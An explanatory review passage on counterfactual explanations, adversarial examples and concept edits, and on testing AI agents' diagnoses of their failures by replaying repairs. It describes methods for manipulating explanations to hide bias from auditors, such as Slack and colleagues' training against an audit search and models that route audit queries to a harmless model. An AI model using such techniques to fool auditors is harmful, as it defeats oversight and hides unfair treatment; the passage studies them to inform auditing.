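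Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search return the same edit. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, and we measure edits by straight-line distance. The shortest edit that reaches the target is then

(target − f(x)) / ‖w‖² · w

where f(x) is the score before the edit and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Wachter and colleagues' search gives this edit when the edited score exactly reaches the target. DeepFool, a method for attacking models, gives the same edit when the target is the decision boundary. In the zebra model, the weights are 2 and 3 and the score has to rise by 0.8, so both methods raise stripes by 0.8/13 · 2 = 0.12 and savanna by 0.8/13 · 3 = 0.18.

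Most models' scores aren't weighted sums, so the result holds only approximately for them, over small regions where the score is close to linear. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared an explanation method with an attack method. Both look for realistic edits by searching inside a generative model, a program that has learned to produce examples like those in the data. The two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and neither holds features such as race fixed. So requiring realism doesn't by itself separate explanations from attacks.

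The researchers then ran the methods on records of people's incomes and of criminal defendants, and checked whether the edits ranked the features in the same order. When an explanation method and an attack method were of the same type, either both direct or both generative, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00. When the types differed, it was as low as 0.63. The type of search mattered more than whether its designers meant to explain the model or attack it. However, the researchers let every feature change, and explanation methods that held some features fixed would probably have looked less like attacks.

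### When the new output is right

Freiesleben argues that the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is that the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but can be right or wrong about a counterfactual. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. Starting from a 3, for example, the search might find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label "9".

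Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that an edit explains something only if the edited features mean something to people, as income does and thousands of pixel values don't. This accounts well for why some edits are useless to a reader, but attacks can also use features that people understand. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do.

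*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) turns Freiesleben's distinction into a requirement for advice. It defines non-adversarial recourse as a small edit that changes the model's output to one that is correct for the edited case. In its example, human experts at a bank can overrule the model, so they will still refuse an applicant who has only learned how to fool it.

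Leemann and colleagues tested three recourse methods and three attack methods on four sets of records, with a simple program standing in for the experts. The attack methods often gave advice that convinced the experts, and two of these methods often did better than Wachter and colleagues' search, though they usually asked for larger changes. The quality of the model mattered more than how the methods measured the size of an edit. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants generally had to go further beyond the recommended change before the experts agreed.

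Leemann and colleagues' test doesn't help much with mistakes. Suppose invisible speckle changes a model's answer about a photograph of a zebra from "not zebra" to "zebra". The edit is small, the output has changed, and the new output is right because the photograph still shows a zebra. The edit therefore passes the test, although it works the same way as an adversarial example.

A barely visible edit that corrects a model's output may reveal nothing about what the model has learned. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports that such edits to a standard set of small photographs could raise an untrained network's accuracy from 9% to over 99%. The edits could not have revealed shortcuts the network had learned, because it had not been trained.

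### The case for realistic edits

Freiesleben gives a reason why searches on images so often find unrealistic edits. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a network has to extrapolate to the rest. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably one that the network never learned to handle. Such an edit may show only how the network behaves on images that nobody will ever give it.

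Concept edits can go wrong in a similar way. Abid and colleagues trained a model on 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds, so that it could use either as a shortcut. They then tested their method on dog pictures the model got wrong, including one that already had water in it and one that already had a bed. A version of the method that edits one concept at a time, without bounds, gave both "add water" and "add bed" as explanations for both pictures. The full method, which can't add a concept it detects in the picture, gave water a lower score for the first picture and bed a lower score for the second.

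"The picture needed water" is a poor explanation of an error when the picture already has water in it, so the bounds seem to help. But the evidence is a few example pictures, with no overall score. The two versions also differ in whether they search over all the concepts jointly, so the bounds may not account for all of the improvement.

The bounds may also have suppressed an answer that was true of the model. The model had trained on dogs with water, and more water probably would have raised its score for "dog". An overseer who saw only the first picture's bounded list could learn about the bed and miss the water.

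### Realism from a second model

A more serious problem arises when a separate generative model makes the edits realistic. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network to read handwritten digits, then used three methods to edit an image of a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method produced one that looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches inside a generative model and produced an image that looked much more like a real 7. The network was highly confident that all three were 7s, so its output is no basis for preferring one of them as an explanation.

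Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish two properties of an edited case x':

plausible: x' could have come from p(x | target)

faithful: x' could have come from p_θ(x | target)

Here p is the distribution of real cases in the target class, and p_θ is the distribution that the model, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. The method draws samples from p_θ by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the model's score for the class, adding a little randomness at each step. "Unfaithfulness" is the average distance from the edited case to these samples, and "implausibility" is its average distance to real cases of the class.

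Their own method, ECCCo, doesn't use a second model by default. It penalises edited cases that the model itself scores as untypical of the target class or is uncertain about. The table shows results on California housing data for a group of ordinary networks and a group trained to generate realistic cases as well as classify them. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
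|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Networks that also generate | Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Networks that also generate | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Networks that also generate | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's edited cases look equally realistic for both kinds of model, with implausibility scores of 0.58 and 0.59, although the two kinds have learned very different things about the data. Someone who saw only these cases could not tell that the ordinary networks had learned an unrealistic picture of the data. ECCCo's score falls from 1.94 to 0.69, so its edited cases do show the difference.

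The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence. On the ordinary networks, ECCCo does only slightly better than REVISE (3.69 against 3.96), and on handwritten digits the methods hardly differ. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo's search and the samples used for comparison both follow the model's own score. A case that is typical of a class according to that score doesn't necessarily show why the model misclassified a particular member of the class.

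The zebra model shows how a realistic edit can hide a fault. Its typical training picture of a zebra has stripes at 0.8 and savanna at 0.9. A generative model trained on the same pictures would probably move our photograph towards those values, perhaps to 0.65 for both. The edited picture would then show a clearer zebra in a more typical setting, and both models would answer "zebra", with the faulty model scoring +0.25 and the sound model +1.0. If the search could also return unrealistic zebras, it might find one with as few stripes and as much savanna as the kudu. The faulty model would still answer "zebra", but the sound model wouldn't. This edit would expose the faulty rule, but a requirement that the edited case look like a zebra would exclude it.

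Spanos and colleagues avoided training their image generator on the street scenes they studied, because it would have picked up the statistical biases in those scenes. But they warn that an outside generator may add a blob resembling a bus, and people may conclude that the bus changed the classifier's answer when the classifier was only reacting to altered pixels. For one of their classifiers, EfficientNet, volunteers judged only 30% of the final images visually correct. When a label changes on one of the other 70%, the cause may be a visual defect rather than the concept.

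A later approach changes the model instead of the explanation. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen, 2026) generates counterfactuals during training and trains the model so that they become plausible and actionable. The resulting models are also more robust to adversarial examples. They should be easier to explain, since the same edit would more often be both plausible and faithful. The method can't be used to explain why an existing model made a mistake, because the training produces a different model.

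### Activations that no photograph produces

Edits to activations raise the same question, but nobody can tell by looking whether they are realistic. Activation patching copies activations from one input's run into another's, so every copied value is real, but the resulting combination may never occur without patching.

Abid and colleagues' bounds only partly prevent unrealistic combinations, since they limit each concept separately. In the earlier example, a photograph with a snow reading of −0.5 could receive enough snow to reach 2.0, the highest reading in the bank. If the same numbers hold for ice, and the snow and ice vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.44, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for "sink" and "toilet", then adding ice also adds some snow. With both additions, the snow reading is −0.5 + 2.5 + 0.44·2.5 = 3.1, far above the snowiest picture's 2.0.

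An unreal state isn't always harmful. In the earlier example with snow and glare, adding snow while holding glare fixed produced a combination that didn't occur in the photographs, but it correctly isolated the model's weight on snow. It would do no harm either if the later layers ignored whatever was unusual about the state. The danger is that the edit may switch on a part of the network that real inputs leave off. Suppose a different model answers "dog" whenever

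z = 0.5·snow + 4·max(0, snow − glare − 0.5) − 1

is above 0. As before, glare = 0.8·snow in daytime photographs, so snow minus glare is never more than 0.2 and the middle term is always 0.

| Case | Snow | Glare | Middle term | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on bare ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| The same, with snow added to the activations | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| The same dog in snow, by day | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
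| The same dog in snow, at dusk | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The concept edit corrects the output through the middle term, which did not contribute to the original mistake or to any other daytime answer. An overseer might conclude from the edit that the model recognises dogs by snow, but by day even the deepest snow adds only 0.5 to the score, which is never enough to change the answer.

The last row complicates this. Snow without glare will occur once someone takes a photograph at dusk, even if it looks impossible because every photograph so far was taken by day. The model will then answer "dog" for any snowy scene, even one without a dog. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the middle term is a dormant fault. The edit wrongly explained the mistake on bare ground, but it revealed an error that the model would make later.

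An overseer can guard against the first problem by recording which parts of the network an edit switches on and checking whether those parts are ever active on real photographs. The overseer can also run the editing procedure without changing any concept, a check that led Canizales and colleagues not to use SPLiCE with VGG19. If the prediction often changes anyway, a change after erasing a concept is poor evidence about that concept.

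### Realism in the test

The edited case doesn't have to be realistic for a diagnosis. Strange cases are sometimes the best way to find out what a model relies on. For example, a picture with hardly any stripes exposed the weight on savanna when a realistic one didn't. But the edit must change the output through something that was also active in the original mistake. The weight on savanna meets this condition because it contributed to the zebra's score of −0.8, but the middle term in the snow model doesn't meet it.

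An overseer can test the predictions that follow from a diagnosis only if they concern inputs that can really occur. The almost stripeless zebra suggests that the model will mistake a kudu on open savanna for a zebra, and the overseer can check this with a photograph of a kudu. The invisible speckle suggests only that the same speckle might work on other photographs. Even if it does, the overseer learns that the model is fragile, but not why it missed a zebra in a photograph without the speckle.

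## Whether explanations can be manipulated or picked to suit

A bank that has to explain its refusals usually runs its own search, on its own model, for edits to the application that would change the decision. This gives it some control over which edit an applicant or auditor sees. It can train the model so that the search gives a misleading answer, or leave the model alone and choose among the edits the search finds. In both cases, the edit it shows would change the decision.

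### Searches that stop in different places

Searches like Wachter and colleagues' usually follow the gradient, as Abid and colleagues' does, and stop when no small change helps. They end at a local minimum, which is better than anything close to it but may not be the best overall.

Suppose a model approves people whose bank account is at most 48 months old or at least 80 months old, and gives its lowest score at 50 months. If the search for an edit moves in whichever direction raises the score, it changes a 50.1-month-old account to 80 months and a 49.9-month-old account to 48 months. These two almost identical applicants get edits of 29.9 months and 1.9 months. The first applicant could also have been approved at 48 months, an edit of only 2.1 months, but the search did not check lower values.

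### A model trained to pass an audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a model's owner could hide unequal treatment from an auditor. The auditor runs a counterfactual search on rejected members of two groups, such as women and men, and compares the average size of the edits it returns for each group. The owner wants the averages to match in the audit but also wants to offer men much smaller edits that would get them approved. The owner therefore trains the model together with a small change, δ, and adds δ to men's records before running the search for them. In one example, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

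The training has two stages. The owner starts by choosing δ and the model's weights to minimise

classification loss + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + size of δ

where f is the probability of approval and the average is over rejected men. This keeps the model accurate and places an approved case very close to each man's record. The owner then fixes δ and adjusts the weights to minimise

classification loss + men's average cost when the search starts from x + δ + (difference between the groups' average costs when it starts from x)²

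The last term makes the audit look fair. To carry out this stage, the owner needs to know how changing the weights would affect the edit the search returns. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for this effect that doesn't require the search's code.

They attacked four searches: Wachter and colleagues' method, a sparse variant of it, a method that steers edits towards typical approved cases ("prototypes"), and DiCE, which returns several different edits at once. One dataset, Communities and Crime, is used to predict whether a US community has violent crime. For that dataset, the disadvantaged group was majority-Black communities, and the good outcome was a low predicted risk.

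| Search | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, starting from x + δ | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

On the other dataset, German Credit, the groups were women and men, and the reported reductions ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 times. These figures are less reliable because the paper reports a difference of 0.06 between the groups for the prototype search, but the averages it gives for women and men differ by 3.47.

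An auditor would not detect the manipulation by checking accuracy. On the crime data, accuracy was 81.2% for an ordinary model and between 77.9% and 81.1% for the manipulated ones. On German Credit, it was 71.1% for the ordinary model and between 69.0% and 72.0% for the manipulated ones. An auditor using Wachter and colleagues' search on the crime data would even have preferred the manipulated model, because its gap between the groups was 0.37, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary model. Checking that the edits are realistic would not help either, because the edits found from x + δ were the most realistic.

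The table gives the size of each edit as its distance from the original record. So an edit of about 1.76 was available to the favoured communities, but the search that started from their real records missed it and returned one of about 35. A search that reliably found the nearest edit would have exposed the model.

Slack and colleagues tested three partial defences, using Wachter and colleagues' search on the crime data:

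- Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the reduction in cost from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. The model's accuracy fell to 75.3%, which they treat as a price of the defence. But this is the accuracy of a model trained to manipulate the search. An honest model would lose nothing, because the noise affects only the search. On German Credit, a completely random starting point worked better than noise.
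- Letting the search change fewer features, from 99 down to 59, removed the cheap edits with little effect on accuracy. This is a poor defence for someone looking for a fault, since a search that can't change a feature can't show that the model relies on it.
- Using a model with a quarter of the parameters made the manipulation much less effective, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

The underlying weakness remained in 2026. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that a counterfactual explanation is still often defined as the closest input that flips the prediction, but common searches often fail to find that input. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared nine earlier search methods on 9,000 cases. The best came within 5% of the shortest known edit in only 41.1% of cases. The paper's own method, which explores many candidate edits in parallel, did so in 94.6%.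 The tests used ordinary networks, so the method's performance on a model trained to mislead it is unknown.

Much of the recent work on "robust" counterfactuals addresses problems other than manipulation. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, looks for edits that still work if the lender retrains or replaces its model. *CONFEX* (2025) is closer to the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, because it measures how much the edit changes when the original input changes slightly. An auditor could use the same measure, though small random changes might miss the specific one that the owner trained the model to respond to.

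### When similar people need opposite advice

Even when nobody manipulates the explanations, a search that always finds the smallest successful edit can give nearly identical people very different edits. For example, if a model accepts an input x whenever |x| ≥ 1, the smallest successful edit is to add 0.99 at x = 0.01 but to subtract 0.99 at x = −0.01.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can avoid this problem for every model. Their theorem covers any explanation that gives each feature a number, including a counterfactual explanation, which gives the amount by which each feature should change. They consider two requirements:

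- Recourse: if a person can get a good outcome by moving no further than some distance r, the explanation points in a direction that achieves it.
- Robustness: the explanation changes continuously as the input changes, without jumps.

In the example, let r be 1.5. Someone at −0.8 can reach −1 but not 1, which is 1.8 away, so their explanation must be negative. Someone at 0.8 can reach only 1, so theirs must be positive. Everyone between them can reach at least one threshold, so nobody's explanation can be zero. But a quantity that changes continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero, so the two requirements contradict each other.

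A method whose explanations change smoothly with the input must therefore leave at least one person without useful guidance. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope of the model's score over nearby inputs, gives 2x when the score is x². At x = 0 this is zero, so it doesn't show a person there how to raise their score, although moving in either direction would raise it.

The result depends on how far people can move. If r is less than 1, people near zero have no recourse, so the explanation can pass through zero there without failing anyone. If r is 2 or more, everyone can reach 1, so the explanation can always point to the right. For any r, the theorem guarantees only that some continuous model causes the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to cause it, because it arises whenever some people must move one way, others must move the other way, and those in between can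 move either way.

This problem does not arise if every point between two accepted inputs is also accepted, as in a linear model, because there is then always a single nearest edit and it changes continuously with the input. For other models, one solution is to give people all their options. At x = 0.01 these are to add 0.99 or subtract 1.01, and at −0.01 they are almost the same. Another solution is to describe the edit using a different feature, such as x², which both people need to raise by 0.9999, though they may not know how to do that.

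A diagnosis can also avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to give a direction for changing the input. "The model rejects everyone with |x| below 1" is equally true for both people. Opposite edits for similar inputs therefore don't prove tampering, and an overseer shouldn't assume that the two errors come from different faults in the model.

### Choosing among many edits

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging a model together all want the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue prefers one the customer can't contest.

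The bank can often choose among many explanations. With a common type of model trained on German Credit, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The available explanations also depend on the model. For a typical person, fewer than half of the edits that changed one model's decision also changed another's. On a breast cancer dataset, many edits to a single feature worked on a linear model, but none worked on a random forest with similarly low error.

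*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) compared two image networks whose accuracy on handwritten digits differed by about one percentage point, but the share of images where a small edit to the activations changed the answer differed by 65 points. Retraining only the final layer could also change the results while accuracy stayed about the same. A company could therefore pick the model with the most convenient explanations and justify the choice by that model's accuracy.

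Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define a cherry-picked explanation as one that isn't the best available by the provider's own criterion. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the five edits that would get her approved are these:

| Edit | Features changed | Distance |
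|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender has to tell her about gender if its criterion is the fewest changes, but it can tell her about the job instead if its criterion is the shortest distance. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that looks at the edits before announcing its criterion can hide the role of gender and still appear to have followed a rule. It may also have a respectable reason to leave gender out, since Ustun and colleagues' recourse method excludes features that people can't change.

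Hinns and colleagues used census records to test whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided edits to sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the shortest edits, the auditor reran the procedure on ten cases and found that some edits were not the shortest. When the provider claimed to choose the edits with the fewest changes, all ten cases were consistent with the claim. The auditor caught the provider only after checking 100 cases, 8 of which contradicted the claim.

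Measuring the quality of the edits is even less useful. Hinns and colleagues ran the search twice for each of 100 choices of random seeds, once avoiding the three features and once without restrictions. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure. Rerunning the provider's stated procedure can confirm that it produces the reported edit, but cannot rule out that the provider tried other seeds or settings and discarded the results.

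With concept edits, the provider can also choose the list of concepts, and could leave out "savanna" to hide how much the zebra model relies on it.

### Moving a concept vector

A provider can keep a concept on the list but change what its vector stands for, because the vector depends on the pictures without the concept as well as those with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of pictures without the concept is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked its effect.

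The zebra model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the striped pictures average 0.9 for stripes and 0.4 for savanna, and we find the vector by subtracting the other pictures' averages from these. Moving along the vector then changes the zebra score by 2 times the vector's stripes part plus 3 times its savanna part.

| Pictures without stripes | Their average stripes and savanna | Vector for "stripes" | Change in zebra score |
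|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of places | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | +1.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 | +2.8 |
| Savanna landscapes | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.2 |

When savanna landscapes are the comparison images, stripes appear to count against "zebra", although the model and the striped pictures haven't changed. Kim and colleagues repeat the fit many times as a precaution, but this would not reveal the problem if every repetition used savanna landscapes, because the results would all agree.

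Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, instead attacked the pictures used to represent the concept, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes moved the network's activations for those pictures towards the average for unrelated pictures or for a different concept. They then ran Kim and colleagues' test of whether moving activations along a concept vector raises a class's score. After the attack, stripes no longer seemed to matter for zebras, and corgis seemed to matter for honeycombs.

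The strength of the attack varied with the class, the concept and the layer, but the attacker didn't need access to the model under examination. Pictures altered to fool one network also hid the importance of stripes in two networks with different designs. Abid and colleagues' search for correcting edits uses the same kind of vector, so anyone who can alter its concept pictures could probably change its explanations too, although Brown and Kvinge did not test this.

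### An auditor with their own search

All of these manipulations require control of the model, the search or the concept pictures. An auditor who runs the search with their own distance measure, seeds and pictures is therefore much harder to mislead than one who reads the bank's explanations. The auditor's settings may be just as arbitrary as the bank's, but nobody chose them to hide something.

This deals with selection, but it only partly addresses a model like Slack and colleagues'. In their setup, the model's owner trains it against a search known in advance, and they note that auditing agencies often publish their tests. They leave open whether the manipulation would still work if the auditor used a different search. The auditor could publish the method but draw the random starting points only after the owner has handed over the model.

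A stronger search should also help, but it can't always guarantee finding the nearest edit. That problem is NP-hard even for a common type of network, and Pal and colleagues' exact solver could prove within their time limit that it had found the nearest edit in only 3,448 of 9,000 cases. Their faster search came within 1% of the nearest edit in 82.7% of those 3,448 cases. In the other 5,552, an auditor can't rule out a much closer edit that the search missed.

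The owner may also control what the auditor gets to test. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack in which a biased model detects queries that don't resemble real data and passes them to a harmless model. The attack targeted LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate the importance of features by testing altered inputs. A search for edits also tests altered inputs, so its queries might be passed to the harmless model too. If the owner also supplies the audit data, the owner can doctor it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies this problem.

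Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. This is good advice when the auditor already suspects a particular fault. But approval rates might not expose Slack and colleagues' model, whose unfairness appears only after the owner adds δ to men's records. When nobody knows what the fault is, the auditor's own edits can suggest what to test, as the grey pixels did in Ignatiev and colleagues' classifier of real and fake digits.

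An auditor who tries several distances and concept lists should keep every edit that any of the settings turns up, not only those that come up every time. In the example of the woman refused a loan, the edit that includes gender comes first by one criterion and second by the other, so an auditor who kept only the consistent results could discard it. Yet one edit that works only if gender changes is enough to show that the model relies on gender, as with race in Wachter and colleagues' law school model. Whoever selects the edits can hide this dependence by leaving that edit out, but can't make it appear in a model that ignores gender.

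## Whether a working repair shows that the fault was found

One way to test an explanation of a failure is to act on it. If a mechanic blames the battery and the car starts with a new one, the mechanic was probably right. Several research groups now test explanations of AI agents' failures this way. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or email. In these tests, a correcting edit is a change to one of the agent's actions.

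### Replaying a failed run

*ReplayRCA*, released in October 2026, makes the strongest case for judging a diagnosis by the repair it leads to. Its agents do office work for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. When an agent fails, a second model is told that the run failed, reads a record of the whole run, and chooses one step and an action to replace it. A program restores the simulation to its exact state before that step, carries out the replacement action, and lets the same agent continue without further help.

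The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any help. The program therefore also runs a placebo control, which restores the same state but repeats the agent's original action. The score, "causal repair", is

(success rate after the replacement action at step t) − (success rate after the original action at step t)

Each rate comes from five continuations. A method that picked a random step and changed nothing had a success rate of 27.7%, but after the subtraction its causal repair was −0.6 points, which differs from zero only by chance.

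The test uses 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. The agents tended to repeat all of these failures, which matters because a correction gets little credit if the failure goes away on a rerun. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models tested, at +51.3 points. The agents succeeded 55.8% of the time after its corrections and 4.5% after placebos at the same steps. The test was too small to rank the models reliably, and for five of the runs, no model's correction worked.

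The usual alternative is to compare a model's answer with the step that an annotator has labelled as the decisive mistake. Such labels are a poor standard because a run often has several steps at which a different action would have saved it, and scoring against the label marks all but one of them wrong. Labels can also reward guessing, since always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some earlier tests. This shortcut does much worse under replay, where GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

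### What the replay score leaves out

A high score shows that the chosen action works, but not where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges this: "Effective intervention is not root-cause attribution." Its example is an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 can save the run, and so can entering the right amount at step 40. Both corrections get credit, but if only the refund is corrected, the agent will probably skip the policy again.

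In one of the real runs, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models corrected the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, made the agent look up an order at step 34. That worked in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. The scores, +80 for correcting the email and +60 for the lookup, don't show whether the agent wrote a bad email because it hadn't checked the order or had everything it needed and made a slip.

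The second model also has to write a few sentences about what went wrong, but these don't affect its score, so a model could misidentify the fault and still get a full score. It can even repair a run without identifying what the agent missed. About half of the runs involved images, such as a photographed form, and in many of these the agent never opened one. Two of the 13 models can't read images, yet they did about as well on these runs as the average model, probably because getting the agent to open the image was often enough.

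### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening in time

An overseer may want to stop a failure before it happens, so *ReplayRCA* has a second test in which a model watches the run as it unfolds. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the model can allow the action or replace it. It can intervene only once, and it doesn't know whether the run will fail.

Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at correcting runs afterwards, but it scored 14.5 points lower on the live test, at +30.6. The other three models' live scores ranged from 4.2 points below to 3.2 points above their scores for correcting runs afterwards, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

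Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions made the agent read something, and they often came before the step it chose when diagnosing the same run afterwards. An agent that has read the right document can still make the mistake later. One model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap, but it does show that an overseer shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

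### Curing a network without finding its fault

Nobody planted the agents' mistakes in ReplayRCA, so there is no independent record of what caused them. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built systems with known faults and scored repair and diagnosis separately.

Each system is a simulated network of 20 genes that, together with three external signals, determine three measurable traits. A hidden fault keeps one gene's activity high or low, or one signal permanently on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. An AI agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. It must name the fault before it can test a treatment, so it can't find a treatment by trial and error and then build a diagnosis around it.

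Seven language models tried 20 networks of medium difficulty. The table shows four of them, with two comparisons.

| | Abnormal traits restored | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| A simple program that blocks each gene once and adds up the effects | 70% | 10% |
| No treatment | 15% | – |

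All seven models were better at restoring the network than at diagnosing it. The simple program restored 70% of the abnormal traits, though it had almost no ability to diagnose. The "no treatment" score is above zero because in three networks the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could move it into that range.

Gogleva and colleagues suggest that treatments can work by compensating for the fault through a gene further downstream. To see how this works, suppose that genes A and D both activate gene B, which sets the level of a trait:

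B = 0.5·A + 0.5·D

trait = B

In a healthy network A and D are both 0.4, so the trait is also 0.4. If a fault holds A at 1, the trait rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the fault instead holds B at 0.7, the trait is again 0.7. The table shows what an agent would see in each case, assuming its interventions override a gene's existing value.

| Experiment | Trait if A is stuck at 1 | Trait if B is stuck at 0.7 |
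|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold B at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Block D | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An agent that blames gene B and treats it will cure the trait even if the fault is in gene A. Because the treatment works equally well whichever gene is at fault, the cure is not evidence for the agent's diagnosis. Blocking D does not cure the trait, but it shows which gene is at fault.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

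The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In 53 of the study's 60 networks, the available experiments could identify the fault. Gogleva and colleagues looked at the networks where some experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, as blocking D does. In 91% of the sessions on these networks, the agent ran at least one such experiment before committing to a diagnosis. It then named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

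In one session the agent suspected a gene labelled G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still blamed G008, and then cured the network. After committing to G008, it had also run an experiment in which a trait should have read 0.79 if G008 were at fault, but the reading was 0.60.

To find out where the reasoning broke down, the researchers gave all seven models the same records of past experiments and two candidate faults, one of them the true fault. When the records included the result each candidate predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time. The models can use a table of predictions like the one in the example above, but they have trouble working out the predictions themselves.

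Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions where they had pushed the true cause both up and down, but in 4% of sessions where they had pushed it in only one direction. They never correctly named a cause they hadn't tested. This is only an association. Testing in both directions may make the fault easier to recognise, but an agent that already suspects the right gene may also test it more thoroughly.

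### Repairs that leave a second fault behind

The gene study used models older than the best ones of December 2026, but a newer model also repairs more faults than it diagnoses. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) planted faults in the navigation software of simulated robots and asked AI agents to fix the code. A repair passes if the robot drives correctly on 21 missions that the agent never sees and the repair meets some other checks.

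In one example, a robot's software has two faults. It steers the robot back towards its route ten times too weakly, and it lacks a line of code that should slow the robot down while it turns. The robot fails six of the 21 missions when only the steering is weak, none when only the line is missing, and 16 when both faults are present. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering, and the robot passed every mission with the line still missing. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing line a dormant fault.

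Opus 5.5 produced a passing repair on 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, but only 17 of these repairs removed both faults. Some of this gap reflects the task more than the model's understanding. The instructions asked for minimal fixes, and without that request 24 of 50 repairs passed and removed both faults. Of the 32 faults that stayed in the code, 18 were settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation, so Opus may have noticed some of these faults but had no way to know how to correct them.

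In a second test, the agent cannot see the code and must pick the cause from a list after requesting measurements of the robot. Opus named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks. Dan then gave four current models a set of measurements that only the true cause could produce. They picked it on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also got a simulator's prediction for every cause on the list, they were right on 89 to 94. Asking the models to write their own predictions made no detectable difference. Gogleva and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models and a very different kind of system.

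### When the fault has to be undone exactly

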